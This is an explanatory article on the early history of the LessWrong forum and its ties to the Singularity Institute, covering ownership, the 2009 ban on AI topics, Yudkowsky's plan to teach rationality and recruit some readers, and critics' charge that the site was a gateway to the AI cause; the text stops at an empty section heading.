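# Rationality and the Singularity Institute's AI agenda on LessWrong

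## The site, the institute and the question about them

LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum about human reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, opened it in early 2009 while working for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The site's declared subject was rationality, but within a few months at least one reader had suggested that it was a place to recruit people for the charity's cause. Members were still arguing about the connection between the site and the charity years later.

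### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, and Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its incorporation to July of that year. Its first purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that AI systems might one day far exceed human intelligence and be dangerous, and the institute concentrated on that danger after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, so for most of LessWrong's early history it still had its old name, which members shortened to SIAI or SI.

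The worry is that an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly until it was far beyond human control. Yudkowsky and his colleagues called this an intelligence explosion, or the Singularity. What such a system did next would depend on its goals. Yudkowsky's term Friendly AI means a very capable AI built so that its goals are good for humanity. An unfriendly AI, whose goals are not good for humanity, would be an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

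Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. They told Karnofsky (2011) that their mission was ultimately to ensure that somebody built Friendly AI before anybody built AI that wasn't Friendly. They were a long way from building anything. One of their main theoretical questions was how a system could keep modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal, and they thought that an eventual construction project might cost several million dollars a year. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees, plus a handful of researchers and fellows who got room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. Its income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff listed "evangelism" as one of their broad categories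 of work, meaning getting more people interested and preparing the ground for a research team.

These rough figures come from a conversation, but they are good enough to indicate the charity's approximate size. A few dozen donors and half a dozen good hires could transform a charity of this size.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Yudkowsky's interest in AI led him to write about rationality. From 2000 he posted on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related topics. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach people there to use Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how far a piece of evidence should shift one's confidence in a claim. He then went largely quiet and worked on AI safety directly. When progress was slower than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required.

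This teaching appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The blog was about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Rice reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, many of them academic economists and philosophers. The list includes Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Overcoming Bias was therefore never a Singularity Institute publication, although Yudkowsky and Hanson soon wrote most of it.

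Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009, mostly written for Overcoming Bias, are known as the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order. They cover many subjects, including evidence, probability, cognitive bias, the use of words, evolution and quantum physics, and some are about AI. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on the blog how suddenly AI might overtake human beings. By then they were planning a sister site where readers could publish their own posts.

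Accounts disagree on whether that site opened in February or March 2009. The older text in LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]* gives February, while the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives early March. Dated posts show that the site began in February and became a community blog in practice in March. The domain was registered on 10 December 2008. On 9 February 2009, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias in *...And Say No More Of It* that the developers were still at work. The first discussion thread, which invited readers to describe how they had become rationalists, is dated 25 February in the archive kept by GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. On the evening of 26 February, American time, Yudkowsky announced in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* that a test version was live. Visitors could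 register and comment, but only administrators could post. On 5 March, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* announced that ordinary users could post too.

Post counts can mislead because the archive appears to reach back well before LessWrong existed. None of Yudkowsky's old essays were on the site at launch, but the developers later imported them with their original dates. Posts dated before late February 2009 come from Overcoming Bias, so they are not evidence of what LessWrong's own members chose to write.

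In *Less Wrong: Progress Report*, posted in late April, Yudkowsky counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, 100 of which had appeared since 5 March. He said the pace of posting exceeded his fondest hopes.

### Karma and editors

LessWrong ran on a modified version of Reddit's open-source code and kept its voting system. Readers could vote each post and comment up or down, and the votes an author received added up to a score called karma. In March 2009 a user needed 20 points to publish a post. Under later rules a vote on a main post was worth ten points to its author and a vote on a comment one point, and the software hid a comment from most readers once its score fell to minus three. Users could cast at most four downvotes for each point of karma they had, so a newcomer with no karma could not downvote.

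Editors also "promoted" certain posts to the front page for their substance, clarity, writing, popularity and importance. Both the members' taste and the editors' judgment therefore shaped what a casual visitor saw. Yudkowsky was the administrator users were to turn to by default. High karma is decent evidence of what active members liked but weaker evidence of what they believed, since users disagreed from the start about whether people voted for quality or for agreement.

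### What the site was for, on paper

LessWrong was described on its front page as a community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The phrase dates from the site's beginning. The website Biostasis copied it in *Less wrong*, along with the opening of the About page, while LessWrong was still in its test phase. In that opening, Yudkowsky (2009, *About Less Wrong*) pointed to experiments in cognitive psychology that had exposed dozens of major flaws in human reasoning, and to probability theory and decision theory as new foundations for understanding minds. He wanted people to apply this work in daily life.

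Rationality in this sense has two parts. Epistemic rationality is forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality is acting effectively to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Neither definition mentions AI. A person could use the same skills to judge a medical diagnosis, choose a career or give to a charity for the poor. Later versions of the About page used diagnosis and charity as examples.

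The About page was less complete about the site's backers. In one version, Yudkowsky credited the Future of Humanity Institute with bringing LessWrong to its readers, added that neither the institute nor Oxford endorsed any particular view on the site, and named the software company Trike Apps as host. He did not mention his employer, the Singularity Institute. That version includes features added after the launch, so it doesn't establish exactly what visitors read in February 2009. By September 2011, the page named both institutes and identified Yudkowsky as a senior researcher at the Singularity Institute. The earlier gap looks more like an oversight than concealment, because he had written openly on Overcoming Bias about where he worked. Still, a newcomer who read only the earlier version would not have learned of the connection.

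### Who paid, who hosted, who owned

*SIAI Fundraising*, a 2011 LessWrong review of the institute's tax filings, lists grants to Yudkowsky for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and a salary from 2006, the year he began writing for Overcoming Bias. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and was currently turning the Sequences into two marketable books on rationality. Writing about rationality was thus part of what the institute paid him to do, which is evidence against the view that LessWrong was merely its founder's hobby.

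A dispute over a wiki page led to a public discussion of who owned LessWrong. In September 2011 PhilGoetz, a prolific contributor, added some points to the LessWrong wiki's entry on group selection, a disputed idea in evolutionary biology, and Yudkowsky removed them. PhilGoetz (2011) then asked in *Who owns LessWrong?* who held the domain, who paid for the servers and whether the site was still a benevolent dictatorship, and Yudkowsky replied that it was.

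A representative of Trike Apps, who signed himself matt, gave the longer answer. His company had registered the domain, created the wiki and paid for the servers, all on behalf of Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute. He wrote that the institute held the moral right to the domain "in a fairly well documented way", although in another comment he assigned it to a coalition of Yudkowsky and the institute that he did not quite specify. He planned to have the registration changed to the institute's name. The company reserved only the right to stop working, and it would hand back control before it did so. Nobody in the thread produced a contract, but matt was disclaiming power that his company actually held, which people seldom do falsely.

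In 2011, Yudkowsky governed the site, a friendly company ran it without charge, and the charity that employed him had the best claim to own it. In its winter 2012–13 fundraising drive, the charity told supporters that it maintained LessWrong and that its salaried staff had written much of the core content. The connection continued after this period. According to a later LessWrong staff page, MIRI owned the domain and the site's team was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop charity that grew out of the institute in 2012.

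### Intention, activity and effect

None of these ties shows that LessWrong was mainly a recruitment channel. Some newspapers have owners with political aims and still mainly report the news. People who argue about whether LessWrong was a "recruitment channel" also often mean different things by the phrase.

Suppose that a church founds a university to strengthen the faith. The professors teach chemistry, law and Greek much as they are taught elsewhere, and a student can spend four years there without studying religion. Some graduates join the clergy, some keep a vague goodwill towards the church and give when it asks, and many never think about it again. The university is mainly religious in its purpose, but not in its teaching, and only partly in its graduates, so learning more about it would not produce a single answer to whether it is mainly a religious institution.

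The same goes for LessWrong. If "mainly a recruitment channel" is a claim about intention, it is about why Yudkowsky and the institute built the site, and the evidence is what they wrote about their reasons. Those reasons could be mixed, since Yudkowsky wrote that he had many ulterior motives for his part in it, and Hanson and Trike Apps presumably had their own motives.

A claim about activity concerns what people posted, discussed and voted for on the site. Such activity can be counted, within limits, but the counts are a poor guide to intention. Yudkowsky believed that too much talk of AI would spoil the site for any purpose, including recruitment, and he had the topic banned for the site's first months. One would therefore expect little discussion of AI there whether he wanted only to teach rationality or wanted recruits and was willing to wait for them.

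The site's effect consists of the beliefs, donations and staff that came from it, and this is where percentages need the most care. If fifty of five thousand readers became donors, the site would have recruited one per cent of its audience, but those fifty might still provide a large part of a small charity's support. It would then be accurate to describe LessWrong both as a rationality forum with a few enthusiasts, judging by its readers, and as a recruitment channel for the institute, judging by the charity's books. Some of the donors would also have found the institute without LessWrong.

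A person can also share many of the institute's beliefs without supporting it. Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but that he was far from convinced they had the right team or the right approach. A reader whom LessWrong persuaded to worry about AI might reach the same position, and it would be odd to call that reader a recruit of the Singularity Institute.

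Yudkowsky held that the site had to serve rationality for its own sake, and that some of the people it trained could then be recruited. Critics charged that rationality was being used to lead readers towards the institute's AI mission. Marshall, a user who had left the site on bad terms, made an early version of this charge in a comment under the April progress report, writing that LessWrong would be the first place to look for "an army of obedient servants". Other members valued the rationality but did not share the concern with AI, or thought that the site should stand apart from the institute whatever the merits of its cause. Still others saw no conflict, because they regarded clear thinking as a precondition for working on AI safety.

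## The founder's plan: create rationalists, then recruit some of them

Yudkowsky published his plan for LessWrong in *...And Say No More Of It* in February 2009, before the site opened. He told readers of Overcoming Bias that he hoped to recruit some of the people he taught, and that this was partly why he would stop talking about AI for a while. On 29 March, a month after the site opened, he extended the idea to other people's causes in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. A cause here is any project that seeks supporters, such as atheism, marijuana legalisation or the Singularity Institute.

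### Why he did not recruit directly

Yudkowsky had tried for years to launch a movement around the Singularity, but in his words it "just wasn't getting traction". Rationality was easier to promote. Most people at least respected the word, and the New Atheists and the enthusiasts for Bayesian reasoning were already moving in that direction. He guessed that if Friendly AI had never been a problem, he would have spent his life teaching rationality and been much further along by 2009.

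Yudkowsky knew this could be an excuse. He wrote that swapping a hard problem for an easier one is a form of running away, but that at some point one has to admit that a method has failed and try another. A reader called Hollerith doubted the premise and thought the Singularity movement already had too much traction. Yudkowsky replied that the best-known versions of the idea were altered versions of his own, that he was glad the public had been slow to adopt them, and that the institute might have to change its name.

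Yudkowsky's new method was first to "produce rationalists" and then to "try to recruit some of them". By rationalists he meant people who can "shut up and multiply", his phrase for letting a calculation of how much good an act would do override one's feelings about it. The case for giving to the institute depended on enormous stakes and a very uncertain chance of affecting them, and feelings respond badly to both. So even when he taught without mentioning AI, he was teaching a habit that helped the institute more than it would have helped an animal shelter.

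His condition was that anyone who acts from an ulterior motive must pursue the declared purpose faithfully, as worthwhile in itself. Someone who writes about rationality to recruit, and keeps bringing up the cause, will write badly about rationality. Readers will then learn less or leave, and there will be fewer rationalists to recruit. The recruiter therefore has to care about the rationalist community for its own sake and accept that many of its members will never join. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, gave his own account of the strategy in 2013.

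Yudkowsky admitted that he had recently broken his own rule by filling Overcoming Bias with posts related to the Singularity. He did so because he had wanted to say these things for years, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in them.

Yudkowsky called recruitment one of the simpler of his ulterior motives and did not list the others. Two days earlier he had written a post about what he ultimately cared about. According to a short summary reprinted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Thing That I Protect*, his cause was a future much better than the present, not Friendly AI as such. If so, AI was a means to that future for him, and better reasoning might help bring it about in other ways. He wrote that many useful paths might lead out of LessWrong, and he feared that talk of Friendly AI could spoil some of them.

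### Serving two aims at once

A commenter called Nominull thought the condition was impossible to meet. Nominull argued that a person can maximise only one thing at a time, so anyone who pursues an ulterior goal at all must be serving the declared purpose less than fully.

Yudkowsky answered in one sentence, asking Nominull to imagine agents who were not perfect Bayesians (ideal reasoners who weigh all evidence correctly) and to consider when maximising "to first order" fails to maximise "to second order". He seems to have meant that an ideal reasoner whose goal was safe AI would teach rationality exactly as much as that helped, so no rule about pure motives could improve the result. But people misjudge what helps. A writer who asks of every essay whether it will bring in recruits will probably overrate the essays that mention AI, because readers who are won over are easier to picture than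 readers who stop reading. Such a writer may recruit more people by not thinking about recruitment while writing.

This reply shows that a fallible person can often serve both aims by attending to one of them, but not that the two aims never conflict. Suppose Yudkowsky has a free week and could write either an essay that would help readers in general or one that would attract a few gifted mathematicians. Nominull is right that one aim then has to give way. Yudkowsky's rule was that recruitment should give way on the site.

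Outsiders could not easily check whether he kept to the rule, because teaching well in order to recruit looks much like simply teaching well. His openness is evidence of good faith, since a recruiter who wanted to deceive his readers would be unlikely to tell them the plan. Later readers could still miss the plan, because the community's summary of the February essay, which *[SEQ RERUN] ...And Say No More Of It* reprinted in 2013, covers the excess of Singularity posts and the two-month ban but leaves out the recruiting.

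### The moratorium

LessWrong asked users on its About page not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle the full range of problems that people can) until the end of April 2009. The stated reason was "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". Yudkowsky gave fuller reasons in the February essay.

The founder wanted to restore the balance after months of writing about the Singularity. He also wanted a forum for a general audience, and feared that a narrow one would shrink until it disappeared. But he gave more weight to the topic's effect on people. He wrote that some subjects, including quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem and consciousness, tend to drive people crazy even when there is truth in them. Friendly AI also drained enthusiasm from the ordinary work it depended on.

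He explained this effect with an old story about a lawyer who spends an hour working in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working that hour at the law firm and donating the pay, which would hire five people for the kitchen. But the personal involvement keeps the lawyer interested and makes a real donation more likely later. Outsiders could do very little of this kind of work for AI research, but plenty for a rationality movement. They could hold events, hand out flyers, write to newspapers, start a magazine or get the psychology of bias taught in schools and workplaces.

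Yudkowsky had seen a concern with AI reduce volunteers' enthusiasm for this work. In theory it should do the opposite, since someone who thinks that flyers about rationality do good has one more reason to hand them out if they might also help a Friendly AI project. But before anyone could run a Friendly AI, somebody had to write and teach it, which required a theory, theorists, money to pay them and enough public interest to raise the money. Handing out flyers was among the earliest steps. People who were fascinated by the last step found the early ones dull, or came to treat the research as sacred and everything else as beneath them. People working only for rationality had no such distant goal to make the flyers seem trivial.

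He offered no evidence for this beyond his own experience, and what happened next on LessWrong partly undermines it. During March and April he wrote a series of essays on how to build a rationalist community. In late April, according to his summary in *The Craft and the Community*, he concluded that the series had encouraged conversation about conversation and had made present accomplishments seem small compared with grander dreams. That is much the same complaint, but this time the distant goal was rationality itself, so perhaps any large ambition has this effect on small tasks.

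One reader of the February essay, who had followed the blog for only two months and had come for the AI posts, begged Yudkowsky to bring them back. He pointed the reader to the archives. Another thought he had done enough promotion, since the institute needed to win over only one billionaire, and should move on to building the AI. A reader named Kennaway objected that software developers no longer work out a complete theory before they write any code, and that someone with a concrete idea for a strong AI should start programming and worry about friendliness once there was something to worry about. If that were right, the project would have needed programmers more than a movement. Yudkowsky replied that a method suited to launching a web company did not suit a machine that starts out less intelligent than its makers and then overtakes them. Someone else was willing to work in the soup kitchen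 on the lawyer's behalf but was not sure what the work was or where to find the lawyers.

Once the site was running, users turned the ban into a joke. LessWrong's wiki entry *Topic that must not be named* records that they called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain in the Harry Potter books. They sometimes called the institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named", although the ban did not cover it. The ban kept AI out of the site's discussions, but regulars still knew about the institute. In the comments on a mid-April essay about why people online fail to act together, one user said they had donated to the institute the night before. Another had invited 27 friends to support it on Facebook and urged everyone else to do the same.

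Users enforced the ban on one another. When someone answered a call for unusual opinions with a list of dissenting views on AI, another user replied that the thread should go no further until May. Someone else asked whether the ban covered decision theory puzzles featuring an imaginary superintelligence called Omega. Anna Salamon, a frequent contributor, thought a sister site for AI could preserve a separate rationalist community even after the ban expired, while others preferred labels that would let readers hide the topic. The ban seems to have worked while it lasted, since none of the 50 posts the archive lists for 19 to 28 March has AI or the Singularity in its title.

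### Sharing rationalists among causes

Yudkowsky wanted the silence to be temporary. In February he had written that he would like Friendly AI to be one of several rationalist causes on LessWrong. Members would sometimes discuss it, and its supporters would come for company and to improve their skills. He thought this would be enough to recruit a fraction of the rationalists. Supporters who tried to steer every conversation towards their cause could expect downvotes.

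*Common Interest of Many Causes* gives the reasoning behind this arrangement. Many causes benefit when the public reasons better, because they need supporters, or at least sympathetic bystanders, who can follow a slightly difficult argument and accept an uncomfortable fact. Yudkowsky called the institute an extreme case of this need. The book edition of the essay uses the institute's later name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

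Yudkowsky thought it was fine that most of the people he trained would not take up his project. "You can't capture all the value you create", he wrote, and trying to can backfire. Atheists and opponents of drug prohibition have almost unrelated causes, but if each group spent a little time on the general habit of facing inconvenient facts, both would gain from the other's work. They could also point their supporters to the same teaching material. He had applied this approach to atheism a few weeks earlier in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, where he asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would lead them to give it up.

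Under this arrangement, supporters of a cause would have to stop talking about it at times, even if they thought it the best cause in the world, and take arguments about priorities to a special forum. Yudkowsky thought they would lose little by this, because calling a project the best invites comparison with every other good project and raises the standard of proof without adding much motivation. The incoming president of an organisation he left unnamed, probably Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute, had noticed that donors responded poorly to "This is the best thing you can do". The X Prize Foundation, which awards prizes for feats of technology, had done very well by offering rich people something cool to support.

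One objection is that a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. Yudkowsky answered that people keep separate mental budgets, spread their gifts to limit their regret if one project fails, and run out of willpower before money. Hearing about another cause might therefore increase the total they give. This is plausible for small donors, but it applies less well to careers. A mathematician who spends ten years on AI theory can't spend them on something else, and the institute needed mathematicians as well as money.

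### When sharing pays

Yudkowsky conceded that his plan might suffer from a commons problem, in which each party gains by taking more than its share of a resource they all maintain. An example with invented numbers shows when this happens.

Suppose that four causes each teach 100 people a year. Each cause can either share, by teaching general skills and mentioning the other causes, or promote, by making every lesson about itself. If a cause shares, 10 of its pupils join it and 5 join each of the other three. If it promotes, 15 join it and none join the others.

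If all four share, each gains 10 + 3 × 5 = 25 supporters, compared with 15 each if all four promote. But if one promotes while the rest share, it keeps 15 of its own pupils and gains 15 from the others, for a total of 30.

| | Gain of each sharing cause | Gain of each promoting cause |
|---|---|---|
| All four share | 25 | – |
| Three share, one promotes | 20 | 30 |
| The same, but the others stop mentioning the promoter | 20 | 15 |
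| All four promote | – | 15 |

A selfish cause therefore promotes regardless of what the others do, because promoting gets it 15 of its own pupils and sharing gets it only 10. If every cause reasons this way, each ends up with 15 instead of 25. The third row shows Yudkowsky's remedy, which is that the common teaching resources could stop mentioning any group that would not share its rationalists or would not tell them that other projects existed. The promoter would then get 15, less than it would have got by cooperating.

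Suppose a cause recruits *s* of its own pupils if it shares and *k* if it promotes, and receives *x* pupils from each other cause that shares. With *n* causes, universal sharing beats universal promotion when *s* + (*n* − 1)*x* is greater than *k*. With the numbers above, this requires at least three causes, since two would only break even. The threat of removal works under the same condition, because a removed cause gets only *k*. Without that threat, a cause gains by free riding whenever *k* is greater than *s*.

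Yudkowsky's two essays differ on this last point. His February argument implies that *k* is smaller than *s*, because constant promotion spoils the teaching and drives people off. If only 8 pupils joined a cause that promoted itself, sharing would be the better choice even for a cause acting alone, and no policing would be needed. In March he allowed for a commons problem, which implies that promotion might work. It probably does work until readers tire of it, so a cause that can wait has more reason to share than one that needs money this year.

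A cause can also free ride by teaching nobody. It would still collect 15 supporters from the other three and could spend its year on direct appeals. It would do better than the causes that taught if those appeals brought in 12 more people, for a total of 27, but worse if they brought in 3, for a total of 18. Yudkowsky's appeals had failed, so teaching made sense for him. An established atheist organisation whose appeals already worked had less reason to teach. His penalty would not apply to such a group, because he aimed it at those who refuse to share the rationalists they create, and this group creates none.

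Later writers found similar problems elsewhere. According to *Failure in the marketplace of ideas*, someone who talks would-be vegans out of their plans can't direct the effort this saves to their own cause, because it spreads across many others. One would therefore expect public discussion to be full of attempts to draw people into particular causes, with few people offering the criticism that benefits everyone. In the EA Forum discussion *Effective altruism and free riding*, one participant concluded that if everybody else always acts uncooperatively, you should too.

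### Who accepted the invitation

In early 2011, a user wanted LessWrong to separate from the institute. Wei Dai, another member, suggested that perhaps the site should instead get other causes to recruit there as well. Wei Dai wondered why they had not already come, since Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome. Plenty of individuals had other interests, but the institute was the only organised cause.

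The question led to a thread, *What other causes are relevant to LessWrong?*, whose author recommended Wikipedia and asked for more suggestions. Members proposed school robotics competitions, free software, cryonics, digitised books, experiments in founding new states and the campaign to change Britain's voting system. Others worried that political projects would cause trouble. Members were mostly describing their own spare-time activities, and nobody named an organisation that had come to LessWrong to recruit.

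They had several explanations. Wikipedia editors and programmers already had places to meet, and GiveWell had its own blog. Many of LessWrong's members had come to read Yudkowsky, so they were already sympathetic to his charity. One commenter thought that the site's association with the Singularity and transhumanism put other groups off, and doubted that members would want to play those topics down to make room. The first two explanations seem sufficient. Yudkowsky had welcomed other causes but given them no particular reason to come. He had also proposed removing uncooperative groups from a common list. Two years later that list apparently did not exist, since a member suggested that the wiki could have a page of links to causes.

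One cause did use the teaching material without joining. Sue Gardner (2011), in *Four essays every Wikimedian should read*, recommended LessWrong posts to Wikipedia's editors while she headed the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the encyclopedia. The posts were about how groups cooperate, and two of them, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* and *Your Price for Joining*, came from Yudkowsky's series of spring 2009. Her use of them was very close to what he had described that March. LessWrong got some benefit too, as a reader who had never heard of it told Gardner that it looked like a place to spend a lot of time.

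Still, as far as the 2011 discussion shows, only the institute was paying to teach rationality. Wikimedia, for example, was not running courses and sending the graduates to LessWrong. In the example above, a cause that shares when no others do wins 10 supporters, but could have won 15 by promoting itself. But the other causes were not recruiting on LessWrong either, so people who might have joined them joined nothing or joined the one organised cause they could see. LessWrong could therefore favour the institute more than Yudkowsky's plan called for, without anyone intending it.

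### Effective altruism as a second cause

The best candidate for a second cause is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. Some of its ideas appeared early on LessWrong. In his 2009 series, Yudkowsky argued that people should usually give money earned in their own profession instead of unskilled hours, and should seek warm feelings and real results through separate acts of charity. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the LessWrong community as interesting partly because so many of its members thought critically about how to do the most good. That December, according to *How old is the effective altruism movement?*, Roko Mijic ran a contest on LessWrong for the best explanation of effective altruism's ideas, and the blogger Scott Alexander won it with an essay on efficient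 charity.

The effective altruism movement did not yet have its name. *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the founding of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, to October 2011. The following month, its directors and those of Giving What We Can, whose founders were Oxford philosophers, decided to choose a name by vote. Wei Dai's remark was therefore fair when he made it but out of date within about a year.

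Effective altruism then did much of what Yudkowsky had hoped another cause would do. It had its own organisations and donors, and it drew on the same readers. *Read the Sequences*, a later EA Forum post, credits Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with getting many valuable people interested in effective altruism. The institute had helped to create rationalists who then joined another movement.

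But effective altruism was too closely tied to LessWrong to be a clean test of the sharing model. *Some early history of effective altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces the movement to four overlapping communities that came together between 2008 and 2012. One consisted of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Another formed around GiveWell, which dates from 2007 and so owed its existence to neither. The EA Forum's entry *History of effective altruism* lists concern about AI among the things that the movement and the rationality community share. A LessWrong reader who became an effective altruist might therefore still end up supporting work on AI safety, which could hardly happen to one who left to campaign for marijuana legalisation.

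Effective altruists also ignored the etiquette that Yudkowsky had thought necessary. He had asked causes to present themselves as cool projects and to keep arguments about which did the most good per dollar in a separate place, but effective altruists made those arguments their main subject.

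## The charge that rationality was a gateway to the AI cause

Critics of LessWrong charged that its lessons in clear thinking existed to lead readers to the Singularity Institute. RationalWiki's hostile article *LessWrong* said that the site's community emphasised rationality "in order to attract those who might otherwise be skeptical of apocalyptic AI". At least one LessWrong member asked why Yudkowsky had spent so much time helping people to become less wrong if he thought Friendly AI was the most important work in the world, and suspected that "everything he does is a means to an end".

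Spelled out as an argument, the charge has five premises:

1. Yudkowsky valued the teaching of rationality as a means of winning support for work on AI.
2. He shaped his core essays so that they would lead readers to his conclusions about AI.
3. Readers did not know this.
4. Habits they learned on the site, such as multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes, made the institute's appeal hard to refuse.
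5. Readers then gave the institute their money or their work.

Someone who accepts all five premises will probably conclude that Yudkowsky manipulated his readers. But if readers knew that his writing on rationality was meant to lead them to the AI cause, the argument describes something more like open recruitment.

Critics also tend not to distinguish between three ways a reader could have become a supporter. In persuasion, readers examine Yudkowsky's reasons and change their minds. In selection, the site attracts people who already lean towards the cause and bores the rest, so nobody has to change their mind. In deception, readers support the institute because someone hid or misstated something they would have wanted to know. Deception would be a serious matter, but anyone with an opinion tries to persuade, and selection wrongs nobody.

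### The motive

Apart from Yudkowsky's own statements of 2009, the best evidence about the motive is a comment by the institute's executive director. *The Singularity Wars* (JoshuaFox, 2013) explained to newcomers how the institute differed from the similarly named Singularity University. Fox, a longtime supporter, wrote that the rationality work had been highly successful as a tactic for bringing in researchers and organisers, but had been a distraction as a strategy for saving humanity from AI.

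Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, replied that the focus on rationality was "quite purposeful". He said that when the institute wrote about high technology, it was not "locating/creating" enough people who could think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky switched to building a community around good thinking. Once the community included many people who accepted certain ideas about human values, the institute "started pushing on AI again".

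Muehlhauser's statement is explicit, but he was answering a complaint that the institute had wandered from its mission, which gave him a reason to make its history look planned. He was also not there at the time. Elsewhere in the thread he said that events on the institute's board between 2007 and 2010 were before his time, and his evidence for the plan was a quotation from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. His comment is therefore weak independent evidence of what Yudkowsky was thinking in 2009, but good evidence that the head of the institute in 2013 saw the site this way and regarded the return to AI as the second stage of one plan.

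Fox partly conceded. He had stumbled on the institute's website in 2005 and assumed that others would arrive the same way, but he now accepted that the rationality work had been much better at bringing in good people. Muehlhauser answered that the writings on AI had brought in many useful people, including Fox, but not enough.

Before he wrote for Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had given one reason for an AI charity to want good reasoners so badly when it could have looked for programmers. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) observed that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, and that those who did it would probably be surprised to find that they had. If the danger comes from mistakes, the psychology of mistakes is directly relevant to it. The draft dates from August 2006, about three months before the blog started, so he did not invent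 the connection afterwards to justify his blogging.

Yudkowsky gave another reason in *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. He said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AI project 30 years later and handing it results that would make its system safe. The builders would need to have worked from the ground up with far more concern than AI projects then showed. On this view, builders had to be worried as well as skilled, so the institute had to find worried people or persuade others to worry.

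The institute described LessWrong to the tax authorities in similar terms. Its filing for 2009, quoted by RationalWiki, called the site an introduction to biases and rationality that was relevant to "optimal philanthropy" and to problems that people must solve before they create a safe and powerful AI. The site's front page mentioned only "refining the art of human rationality". Both descriptions are true. A charity has to explain in its tax return how its activities serve its mission, so the filing could be expected to mention AI whatever the staff privately thought the site was for.

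RationalWiki goes further and asserts that Yudkowsky considered LessWrong useful only insofar as it advanced the institute's work. It cites his remark about judging a post "in proportion to how much it helps construct a Friendly AI". A LessWrong member quoted the remark at greater length, and in that version Yudkowsky also judged a post by how much it got people "to participate in the human project". RationalWiki leaves out this second standard, which is vague but broader than Friendly AI.

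In the 2015 preface to *Rationality*, the book edition of the Sequences, Yudkowsky said he had written the essays to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems" rather than do better in their everyday lives, which he now considered his second-largest mistake. He may have chosen that focus to recruit people to work on AI, or because he found large problems more interesting. He was also clearly pleased that the essays had helped a surprising number of people. The preface suggests that teaching rationality was a means to another end for him, but it doesn't show that it was only a means.

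### Whether the essays led to AI

In November 2007 Yudkowsky published a long run of essays on Overcoming Bias, several of them about how evolution works. In December he revealed that he had been preparing readers for a point about AI. He wrote in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* that it was incredible that one little issue could need so much prerequisite material, and that for the past month he had been meaning to write about it "in just a few days". He published the essay he had been working towards, *Fake Utility Functions*, the next day. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who believed they had found one amazingly simple rule that would make a superintelligent machine safe. He told readers that the essay ought to be an anticlimax, because they already knew virtually all the concepts in it.

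A good teacher prepares a difficult lesson this way, but so does someone who wants an audience to accept a conclusion it would have resisted at the start.

Muehlhauser later wrote that the institute went back to AI once enough people could see that "value is fragile", which means that a future lacking even one important part of what humans care about might be worth very little. Yudkowsky's 2007 essays were groundwork for that belief. A person can weigh evidence well and never consider it, or consider it and decide that it is false. So at least here, the essays taught a particular belief that the institute needed its supporters to hold, rather than a general thinking skill.

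Yudkowsky drew on the earlier essays in another way during his debate with Hanson at the end of 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he claimed that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights, though he admitted that he had not yet said much about this on the blog. He asked readers to remember how lawful (governed by general principles) intelligence had seemed before they began reading him, compare this with how lawful it seemed now, and extrapolate. This is a poor argument, because Yudkowsky had spent more than a year telling readers that intelligence was lawful, and the change in their views reflected his persuasiveness at least as much as anything about intelligence.

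Yudkowsky also called the essays "heavily interdependent" in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, and suggested reading them in chronological order. This does not by itself show that they were leading readers to a single conclusion. Algebra textbooks are interdependent too, and most of what Yudkowsky taught can be used without involving AI. When the mathematical physicist John Baez interviewed him in 2011, Yudkowsky was planning a 27-chapter book on the basics of rationality. He listed evidence, simplicity, truth, the importance of sometimes changing one's mind, and the main biases that stop people from doing so. He did not go through all the chapters, but everything he named would be just as useful to someone who thought AI was harmless.

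The claim that he shaped the essays to lead readers to the AI cause is therefore right about some of them, but not about the whole, unless one thinks, as many of his supporters did, that learning to weigh evidence leads people to that cause by itself.

### What readers knew

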